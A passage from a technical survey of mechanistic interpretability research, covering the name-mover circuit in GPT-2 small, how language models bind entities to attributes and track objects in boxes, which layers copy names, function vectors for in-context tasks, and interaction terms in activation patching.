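The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both signals are reversed, the name movers copy "John", and the model's output favors it almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary". So the S-inhibition heads mainly write position information. This information seems to depend on the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Patching from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences equally, left the logit difference unchanged.

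#### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so another head must already have written the location of the first "John" there. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' value inputs identified two pairs of heads. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They can do this because previous token heads have written at "went" that "John" came before it. Wang and colleagues confirmed this link by path patching to the induction heads' keys at "went".

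They then replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with those from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its positions, the drop was less than 8 per cent as large. These heads therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The token signal presumably comes from the state at the second "John", which already contains the name.

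This part of the account is less complete than the part about name movers. Induction heads normally raise the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, here "went", and Wang and colleagues did not find out how the S-inhibition heads turn such an output into a position. The other three heads in these groups, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less clear attention patterns and act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

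#### Missing parts

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads changed their outputs. Of the eight backup heads they selected, four already behaved like weaker name movers, two attended equally to both names, and one preferred "John". An intervention can therefore change a head's role.

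The researchers also ran the 26 heads alone, with the outputs of all the others replaced by averages, and recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. A smaller set without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model. Neither set is complete. When the researchers searched for heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model differently, the two scores differed by up to 3.09. The study left the MLPs in place. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

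If the model avoids repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the story, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

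### How a model could link an object to its box

In the name task, a model can find the answer by excluding the repeated name. This doesn't work for "The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2. Box 2 contains the". Each object appears only once, so the model has to retrieve the one in Box 2. Researchers call the link between an entity and its property *binding*.

To select the object, a head could carry several kinds of code to the last position. An order code would mark the answer as part of the second pair in the text. A code based on the partner would contain "Box 2", which later heads could use to find the object next to that label. A code could also point to "peach" itself, or an earlier head might already have copied the word.

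Patching can separate these possibilities if each predicts a different answer. In a constructed example, the original prompt lists the apple in Box 1, the peach in Box 2, the clock in Box 3 and the book in Box 4, and asks about Box 2. The second prompt starts with "The book is in Box 3", puts other objects in the other boxes, and asks about Box 3. The researcher then patches the last position's state from the second prompt into the first.

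| What the patched state carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Order: the first pair | "apple" |
| Partner: Box 3 | "clock" |
| The object: a pointer to "book", or the word itself | "book" |
| Nothing that selects an object | "peach" |

A researcher can tell a pointer from a copied word by leaving the book out of the original prompt. A copied word can still produce "book" when a pointer would have no target.

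Researchers first proposed a single code for linking entities to their attributes, and later a mixture of codes. According to the review of earlier work in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models use a "binding ID" to link the representations of an entity and its attribute. In 2024, Dai and others identified an ordering code that causally controls these links. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and others reported that models combine positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which roughly correspond to the order, partner and pointer codes above.

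*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study also found that order codes work best for entities near the beginning or end of the prompt, and that their effect spreads to neighbouring entities. A code for the fifth pair may also favour the fourth and sixth, which would explain why a model with many pairs to track needs other codes as well.

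### Four groups of heads for objects in boxes

In 2024, Prakash and others traced the heads that retrieve the name of an object the prompt places in a box. In later work, Prakash and others described the process as a "lookback", in which a later token uses a code to find the earlier token with the matching code, then retrieves information from it. Tang and colleagues tested whether this process still works when the contents of the boxes change. Their prompts describe seven boxes, give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the".

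They found four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained partly on computer code, and gave them the same letters as in the 2024 study. In the order in which the heads act, the groups are:

- Group D works in early layers at the first mention of the box number. These heads attend to the phrase that names the object and record the object's place in the order.
- Group C works in middle layers at the box number in the question. These heads attend to the earlier mention of that number and retrieve the order code.
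- Group B works in middle layers at the last token, "the". These heads attend to the box number in the question and bring the order code to the last position.
- Group A works in later layers at the last token. These heads use the code to attend to the object and raise its score.

Tang and colleagues found the groups by path patching backwards from the scores, using 200 prompts. They did this once for objects in the initial description and once for objects that an instruction added.

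| Group | Heads for described objects | Heads for added objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 37 |
| B | 26 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 21 |

The two sets overlap considerably in groups A and B but very little in groups C and D. The model seems to register described and added objects with different heads, then retrieve them with many of the same ones. The early heads in the two sets still function similarly. When Tang and colleagues replaced the group D heads of one set with those of the other, the model retrieved the objects more accurately than when they replaced any other group.

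This evidence is weakened by the second prompt, which replaced every object but kept the boxes in the same order. A head that writes only an order code would produce almost the same output on both prompts, so path patching would miss it. The search may therefore have favoured heads whose output also depends on the object.

A separate experiment tests the order code more directly. The original prompt puts the apple in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, then adds the map to Box 3 and the photo to Box 1. In the second prompt, Box 1 holds the second object described and the first object added. Tang and colleagues patched the last position's state from the second prompt into the first, which still asked about Box 1. Patching in the middle layers made the model answer "jade" or "map", the objects in the corresponding places. If the state had encoded "Box 1", the answers would have stayed "apple" and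 "photo". If it had carried the answer word itself, the model would have named an object from the second prompt.

They then learned which directions in the last position's state carried this information. The directions that worked for described objects also worked for added ones, and vice versa. The late heads can therefore use the same kind of code for both, regardless of which early heads wrote it.

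The circuit explains only part of the answer, because Tang and colleagues traced only the first word. CodeLlama-13B's most likely first word was a correct object for 91 per cent of prompts with one added object, but the model listed the full contents correctly for only about 19 per cent. It usually named only the described objects or only the added one.

#### No running list of contents

Tang and colleagues used linear classifiers to test whether the model keeps a list of every box's contents and updates it after each instruction, as a person might. At the last token, the classifiers were close to 90 per cent accurate at determining whether a mentioned object was in the queried box, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They identified which box each object was in less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The queried box's earlier and final contents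 also became readable in the same layers rather than in successive layers.

The results suggest that the model gathers the relevant objects only when it reaches the question, although a linear classifier can miss information stored in another form. The 90 per cent figure also overstates the classifiers' performance, because most objects are not in the queried box. Of the objects that the classifiers placed in that box, only 57 per cent were there.

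Gathering information this way has a weakness when an object is removed. In CodeLlama-13B, "Remove the jar from Box 2" made the jar less likely relative to other objects even when the question was about a different box. The cause seemed to be a removal marker at the word "jar", which doesn't specify which box the jar left. When Tang and colleagues erased this marker, the model listed the removed object again, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect.

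They used this to predict errors, with 300 prompts for each case. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a hat from a box that never contained it | 84% | 49% |
| Removing a pill from one of two boxes with a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removing a peach, then putting it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the marker corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the errors in the first two cases. In the third, it corrected only 24 per cent for the smaller model and 50 per cent for the larger one, perhaps because the model must also account for the order of the instructions. Tang and colleagues searched for the circuit that uses the marker but did not find it.

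### A code for the entity and the relation

A one-dimensional order code isn't enough when each entity has several properties. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, the model must encode both which person each city goes with and whether that person comes from it or lives there. Dai and colleagues propose that models arrange such facts in a grid. Each cell combines an entity index, such as 2 for the second person, with a relation index, such as 2 for the second kind of relation.

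They tested the idea in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with short texts about several people or objects. For each attribute, such as "Perm", they used a form of linear regression to predict its two indices from the layer 15 state at that attribute. Two to five directions were enough for a good fit. When they plotted the attributes along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid.

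To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues used a question that doesn't state the relation, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to". If Sean lives in Perm and Jose was born in Austin but lives in Berlin, the answer is "Berlin". The model has to infer the relation from the example about Sean and take the entity from "Jose". Changing only the relation index in the state at "Perm" in the question lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the same person's other attribute. Changing the entity index at "Jose", or either index at the last token, had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the attributes' states along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

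#### Finding the heads that carry the code

Their test for individual heads uses a pair of prompts. In the second, Sean comes from Perm and lives in Phoenix, while Jose was born in Berlin and lives in Austin. The question is still "Sean to Perm, Jose to" and the answer is still "Berlin", but "Berlin" is now Jose's birthplace, so the code for the answer changes from the second person's second relation to the second person's first relation.

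If a head at the last token carries only the word "Berlin", patching in its output from the second prompt changes little, because the word is the same in both prompts. If the head carries the grid code, the patch directs later heads to Jose's first relation in the original prompt, which is Austin, and the score of "Berlin" should fall. The test therefore distinguishes heads that select the answer from heads that have already copied it.

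Dai and colleagues patched each head separately on 300 prompts from each of five subject areas. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had large effects in both models. They then replaced head outputs with averages, starting with the heads that had the largest effects. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed randomly chosen heads. This is causal evidence that these heads matter for the task, although averaging their outputs may also remove content unrelated to the grid.

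Directions learned on one subject, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly on another, so the same grid does not work for every text. The directions worked better after Dai and colleagues shifted the states by the average difference between the two subjects. The code reflects meaning as well as order, since attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar codes. In real documents, the indices were easier to read when the text resembled the training examples.

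Reading the code can reveal the right binding in the model's states even when the model's answer follows a stereotype. In a test with 400 examples, texts stated the genders of a nurse and a chief executive indirectly, through where each lived. When the facts contradicted a stereotype, the grid identified the right person in 94 per cent of cases. Asking the model directly gave the right answer in about 56 per cent, a figure Dai and colleagues estimated from a chart in an earlier study.

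### Which layers copy a name

After the model selects a token, heads still have to copy it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues looked for the layers that do this in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They placed 100 names in five simple prompts, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question asking for the friend's name.

Their first method gives the last position access to the name in only one window of layers:

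1. Run the prompt with "Einstein" up to the start of the window, and save the state at the name.
2. Insert that state into a prompt with another word in place of the name. Let the last position attend to it only inside the window, and save the last position's state at the end.
3. Insert this second state into a new run of the prompt without "Einstein", and let the model finish.

No other token can attend to the name during these runs, so the identity has to reach the last position through direct attention in the window.

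He and colleagues tried windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the right person, while the best windows in the second half did so almost every time. Success peaked or rose steeply around layer 20, dropped around layer 24 for the two shorter windows, and recovered near the end. This suggests that two separate groups of layers copy names.

Blocking the last position's attention to the name gave similar results. He and colleagues set the attention weights to zero after the softmax, which left the weights on other tokens unchanged and avoided the rescaling that complicates ordinary attention knockout. Blocking an eight-layer window in the first half of the model caused few or no errors, while blocking most windows in the second half caused many. Blocking layers near the 24th caused almost no errors in four of the five prompts.

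#### The words around the name

He and colleagues then let the last position read the name but stopped all other tokens from reading it. Almost half the time, the model gave another form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the prompts, it also gave many completely wrong answers. One of these prompts is a question about which item in a list is a person's name, and the model answered "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel".

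The surrounding words could help by storing a copy of the name or by helping the last position attend to it. To test the first possibility, He et al. blocked attention from the last position to the name but let the surrounding words attend to it. The model then got almost every answer wrong, so these words don't usually store a usable copy.

The evidence for guidance is stronger. In the two prompts with many wrong answers, blocking other tokens from reading the name made the last position attend to it much less in late layers. Restoring the last position's original attention weights brought back the right person in almost every case. Letting the surrounding words read the name in only two layers, even layers as early as 5 and 6, also helped substantially. In these prompts, early attention by other tokens affects where a late layer attends, much as the early heads in the name task steer the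 name movers.

This explanation doesn't cover the other three prompts, where attention to the name hardly changed but the model still often gave a different form of the name. He and colleagues suggest that reproducing the exact word requires a different computation from identifying the person.

He and colleagues also report an exception to the rule that surrounding words don't store the name. When the last position could not read "Einstein", adding "a physicist" after the name led to more correct answers. Adding "an athlete" or "a human" did not help in the same way. They conclude that a correct and specific description can store the name. But the same pattern could arise if the model sometimes guessed a famous physicist. They argue that "a physicist" fits more than one person, but that doesn't rule out guessing. Giving the model the description without the name would test for it.

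### A fact stated in the prompt

To answer "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", a model could attach "Pepper" to "dog" in the question and read the answer from there. This would resemble the recall of stored facts, where attention heads read from the subject's enriched representation. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested this in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B.

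The second prompt is the same except that the dog is named Rocky. Jumle started both answers with "Your dog's name is", then patched the residual stream at one position from the Pepper run into the Rocky run. The score was the share of the difference between "Pepper" and "Rocky" that the patch restored.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching "dog" in the question, best layer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
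| Patching the dog's name in the first sentence, best layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocking attention from the answer position to the name, layers 23–27 | 0.59 of the effect lost | not tested |

Patching the question's "dog" restored nothing in any layer of either model, so the state at that word didn't contain a usable copy of "Pepper". It could still contain a pointer to the name's position. Both prompts put the name in the same place, so the pointer would be identical in the two runs and patching it would have no effect. Jumle acknowledges this possibility.

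Patching the name should give full recovery in the first layers, because the name is the only difference between the prompts. But the effect lasted well beyond them. It declined only in the last layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and dropped sharply at layer 19 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B. Until then, restoring the name at its original position was enough, even though every other token had already been able to attend to "Rocky". This indicates that the models retrieve the name late and don't depend on earlier copies.

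Attention knockout in Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the view that the answer position reads the entity's name in late layers, but it doesn't show that the information arrives only by this direct route. Blocking attention from the answer position to the name had an effect only in the last window of layers, where it removed 59 per cent of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Jumle attributes the rest to relay tokens, which read the name and pass the information on. The answer position may also have read some of this information directly before layer 23, and the experiment didn't separate these routes. The 59 per cent estimate comes from only seven facts and has a 95 per cent interval of 41 to 81 per cent.

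### Common steps and different codes

In the name and box tasks, middle-layer heads bring a code to the last position, and later heads use that code in their queries to find the word to copy. The results from the Qwen models fit this sequence but don't identify the heads. Position matters in both tasks, but GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads mark where not to attend, while the order code for boxes marks where the answer is. Content also contributes, through the token signal in GPT-2 small and the lexical mechanism in later models.

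The copying stage seems more general than the earlier ones. CodeLlama-13B uses many of the same late heads for described and added objects, but few of the same early ones. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Merullo and others, which found that other tasks also use components from the name task, and another by Tigges and others, which found similar mechanisms across training and model sizes. However, the individual heads need not match. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with direct effects on the scores didn't attend to either name.

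Retrieving an entity from the prompt differs most clearly from recalling a stored fact in where the answer comes from. When GPT-2 XL recalls a fact from its weights, restoring the state at the end of the subject recovers much of the answer, because earlier layers have added information about the subject there. In Jumle's test, restoring the subject in the question recovers none of it, because the answer is still at the position where the prompt stated it. A researcher who patches only the subject could therefore find a large effect for stored facts and none for facts stated in the prompt, even though attention delivers the answer in both cases.

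## Heads that carry the task or the relation

The prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" contains neither the answer "dirty" nor the word "opposite". The model has to work out the task from the examples, an ability called *in-context learning*, and apply it to "clean". Information about the task can reach the last position only through attention. Some heads therefore carry information about what to do with the entity, rather than the entity itself or its attribute.

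### Building a function vector

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from a simple test. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while GPT-J processed a new word without examples. GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. To find the heads behind this effect, they used the following procedure:

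1. For each task, run 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make prompts with shuffled answers, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold".
3. In 25 shuffled prompts per task, replace one head's last-token output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this gain over prompts and tasks to get the head's AIE, and repeat for every head.
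5. Take the heads with the highest AIE and add up their averages for one task. The sum is that task's *function vector*.

Let $\bar a_h^t$ be the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, $\tilde p$ a shuffled prompt from the set $\tilde P_t$, $y$ its right answer, $T$ the set of tasks and $A$ the set of chosen heads. Then

$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\Big[P(y \mid \tilde p,\, a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

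$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^t$$

Unlike the AIE described earlier, this version patches in the head's average output for the whole task rather than its output on one matched prompt. It also averages over tasks (18 for GPT-J), so it favours heads that contribute to many tasks over heads that specialise in one.

Every answer in a shuffled country–capital prompt is still a capital, so the prompt still shows what kind of answer is expected. A head that only makes city names more likely should therefore have little measured effect in step 3. The strongest heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

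### Adding the vector to other prompts

The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. They used ten heads for GPT-J and 100 for Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
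|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only words that GPT-J handled correctly after ten real examples, so the vector restored 57.5 per cent of what the model could already do, not of the whole task. Without examples, adding the average residual stream at the same layer instead of the summed head outputs reached only 9.5 per cent. On 34 further tasks, the function vectors reached 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B.

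The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the French translation vector it continues with "tous les jours".

Adding and subtracting some vectors can produce a vector for a new task. Given a list of countries, one vector makes GPT-J copy the last country, another makes it name the capital of the first, and a third makes it copy the first. Adding the first two vectors and subtracting the third should make GPT-J name the capital of the last country. This combination was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-J given ten examples. The same method was right only 7 per cent of the time for antonyms and 6 per cent for French translation.

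### Why late insertion fails

Function vectors work best when added in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in the last ones. A vector that directly raised the scores of the right answers would work in any layer, because the residual stream carries an addition through to the output. Later components must therefore respond to a function vector for it to work. For example, the middle layers can use the vector when they retrieve the capital of Brazil, but only if it is added before they run.

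Late insertion could also fail because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, which would make a vector of fixed length too weak. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) varied the strength of the vector as well as the layer, and insertion still worked best between layers 2 and 8. Nadaf built the vectors from differences in the residual stream, not from head outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about function vectors made from heads.

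Antonyms also show that the model must do more than add a vector to a word's embedding. The antonym vector $v$ works in both directions. If it worked by addition alone, "big" plus $v$ would give "small", and "small" plus $v$ would give "big". Adding $v$ twice would then lead back to "big", which is possible only if $v$ is zero.

Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary explains only part of their effect. The top tokens for the capital-city vector include "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while those for the antonym vector include "lesser" and "counterpart". When the researchers substituted new vectors that matched the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, accuracy without examples fell from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent for antonyms. With vectors that matched all 50,000 tokens, accuracy was 39.6 per cent for antonyms but 29.0 per cent for capitals. A function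 vector thus differs from the output of Pythia's relation heads, which directly promote many answers of the requested kind.

### Newer models and visual relations

Function vectors work better in some models than in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them and two other methods of controlling a model's output on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

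Nadaf's results also vary with the model. He tested 12 tasks in six versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy at forming past tenses was between 82 and 98 per cent in every model. Accuracy at naming a word's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", was 8.5 per cent in the base Llama model and 90.2 per cent in the base Gemma model. With the vector, models did better on tasks they could already partly do without it. His prompts named the task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the vector may have strengthened an instruction already in the prompt.

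In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two models that process images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt showed four example images and named a pair of objects in each. All four pairs had the same relation, such as one object above the other. The model then had to name the object in that relation to a given object in a fifth image. In the corrupted prompts, each of the four pairs had a different relation. The researchers averaged head outputs and ranked the heads by AIE as before, and report that the resulting vectors improved accuracy on prompts without examples.

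These models are weak at the task. On artificial images, four examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy only from 19.5 to 26.8 per cent, and OpenFlamingo's from 4.8 to 9.7. Fu and colleagues trained the vectors further, leaving the model unchanged, and got better results than with examples. They also combined vectors to solve analogies with relations they had not trained on. But a trained vector is no longer a sum of outputs the heads produce by themselves, so its success is weaker evidence about what those heads carry.

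### What averaging removes

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one prompt, including the answer. A head that writes "dirty" in one prompt and "slow" in another can therefore be essential and still have a low AIE. The average keeps the prompts' shared format as well as the task.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* presented seven tasks as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions for the same task. In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from French prompts made French words for the opposite of "salty" more likely, while one from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted an opening bracket. Yet patching averages from one format into another identified the same heads. The formats seem to share these heads,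 but the heads' outputs depend on the format.

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task in every format. In all four models, the top five heads by this measure did not overlap with the top five by AIE. Vectors built from the heads with similar outputs gave more consistent results across formats, but had little effect on predictions for prompts without examples. A head's output can therefore identify the task well without having much effect on the prediction.

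Averaging also hides how each prompt's examples contribute. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate function vector for every prompt, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They then obtained a vector for each example by letting the last position attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and inserting the sum preserved most of that vector's effect.

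When some examples in a prompt fit more than one task, the heads attended more to the examples that fit only one. "Sheep → sheep", for instance, fits both forming plurals and copying. Giving the ambiguous examples the attention keys of clear ones removed this preference. Information from earlier examples strengthened the preference, which improved the function vector.

### Choosing the heads

Ten heads for GPT-J is a practical choice, not a count of the heads that carry a task. When the researchers built vectors from different numbers of heads, accuracy levelled off at around ten for most tasks, although it kept improving for some. A different cut-off would give a somewhat different vector. For larger models they increased the number roughly in proportion, using 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, or about 2 per cent.

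Selecting the highest AIEs also leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on labeling pairs of numbers "A" or "B" by a rule they could infer from four examples. Among heads that responded to the example labels, Wang found "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three models and two kinds of rule.

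The effects of the two groups can mask each other. In the smallest model, on one kind of rule, removing the writers lowered the log-probability difference between the labels by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. That model chose the right label only 54.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, so the balance may be different in a model that does the task well. The roles also depend on the task, since a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one of the rule tasks supported correct answers on antonyms.

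### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Inserting a function vector can be enough to make a model perform a task. However, the experimenter builds this vector by summing the average outputs of heads in several layers, then inserts the sum at a single layer, which the model never does on an ordinary prompt. Removing those heads while the model processes real examples is a better test of whether it normally relies on them.

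Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed induction heads as a major source of in-context learning. To find the induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that followed it in the first. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

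Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. The two groups share few heads, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, this time not removing the heads most typical of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

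This is good evidence that models use function-vector heads when they learn from examples, although replacing a head's output removes everything it does, not just its contribution to the function vector. The comparison also somewhat favours these heads, because they are chosen by AIE, which measures their effect on this type of prompt, while induction heads are chosen by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selecting and testing heads, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

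The earlier work instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Both groups may therefore help models use context, but in different ways.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

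### Exchanging a variable or a word

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the rule and the answer can be separated within one prompt. Each example has two random tokens followed by a repeat of either the first (an ABA rule) or the second (an ABB rule). After two examples, Llama 3 70B completed a third correctly 95 per cent of the time.

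Take the shortened prompt "cat dog cat, sun pen", where the answer is "sun". A head at the last position could carry the variable, "repeat the first word", or the word "sun" itself. Yang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with two kinds of patch:

| Source of the patch | Its own answer | If the head carries the variable | If the head carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog cat cat, pen sun" | "sun" | "pen" | "sun" |
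| "cat dog cat, pen sun" | "pen" | "sun" | "pen" |

The first source has a different rule but the same answer. A head that carries the variable would direct the model to the second word of "sun pen" and change the answer to "pen", which is wrong for both prompts. The second source has the same rule but a different answer, so only a head that carries the word would change the prediction.

The patches revealed three groups of heads. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example record which earlier word the third one repeats. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the last position read from those third words and predict the variable that comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* at the last position use that variable to find the right word and copy it. The attention patterns fit these roles. For an ABA rule, for instance, the retrieval heads attend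 to the first word of the unfinished example.

The function-vector procedure would tend to miss the retrieval heads, because they copy different words in every prompt and their outputs would largely cancel in the average. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads should remain after averaging, since they depend on the rule. Yang and colleagues also found that these heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads, which match particular tokens.

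The "variable" may be as simple as "first" or "second", since the symbol abstraction heads, according to Yang and colleagues, copy a word's relative position within its example. That would resemble the order code for objects in boxes, except that the model infers the position from a rule instead of getting it from the question.

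## Why a head's measured effect depends on the other heads

Most rankings of heads come from changing one head at a time. These rankings can miss important heads because how much a head changes the score often depends on the other heads. If two heads can each supply the right name, removing only one changes little, so both look unimportant. If a head is useless without another head's output, restoring it alone in a corrupted run also changes little.

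Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two cases to logic gates. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In an AND circuit, the score is 1 only if both heads output 1. In an OR circuit, the score is 1 if at least one of them does.

| Intervention | Effect in an AND circuit | Effect in an OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A alone | 1 | 0 |
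| Noising A and B together | 1 | 1 |

Denoising one head at a time misses both heads in the AND circuit, and noising one at a time misses both in the OR circuit. Most real heads fall between these two cases, so we need to measure how much the noising and denoising results differ.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain such a measure from the four runs that the two directions already require. In the constructed Space Needle example, the logit differences were:

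| Rest of the model | Head output from the corrupted prompt | Head output from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Clean | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The clean head output is worth 1.5 in the first row, which is the denoising effect, and 0.9 in the second, which is the noising effect. The *interaction term* is the second minus the first, here −0.6. With $x$ for the clean prompt, $x^*$ for the corrupted one and $M$ for the head output,

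$$\mathrm{INT} = \big[Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*))\big] - \big[Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)\big]$$

The noising effect is therefore always the denoising effect plus the interaction term. The same term also explains why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. The direct effect, with the head held at its corrupted value, is $Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)$, or 5.1 in this example. If we add the denoising effect, the direct effect and the interaction term, both mixed runs cancel and only the total effect remains:

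$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{denoise}} + \big[Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)\big] + \mathrm{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x^*)$$

In numbers, 1.5 + 5.1 − 0.6 = 6.0.

Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for both the denoising effect and the noising effect. Pearl's version is the denoising effect, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the *pure indirect effect*; they use "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect. Both usages are valid because the choice of reference prompt is a convention. If we take the clean prompt as the reference and measure the effect of changing to the corrupted one, Pearl's formula gives the noising effect with its sign reversed. But the "natural indirect effects" in two papers may be different quantities, so the names "denoising effect" and "noising effect" are safer.

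### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction term depends on how much the two prompts change the model's internal states and on how nonlinear the later computation is. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else in the residual stream to which the head adds its output. The four runs contain neither change, one of them, the other, or both, so their states form the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

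$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

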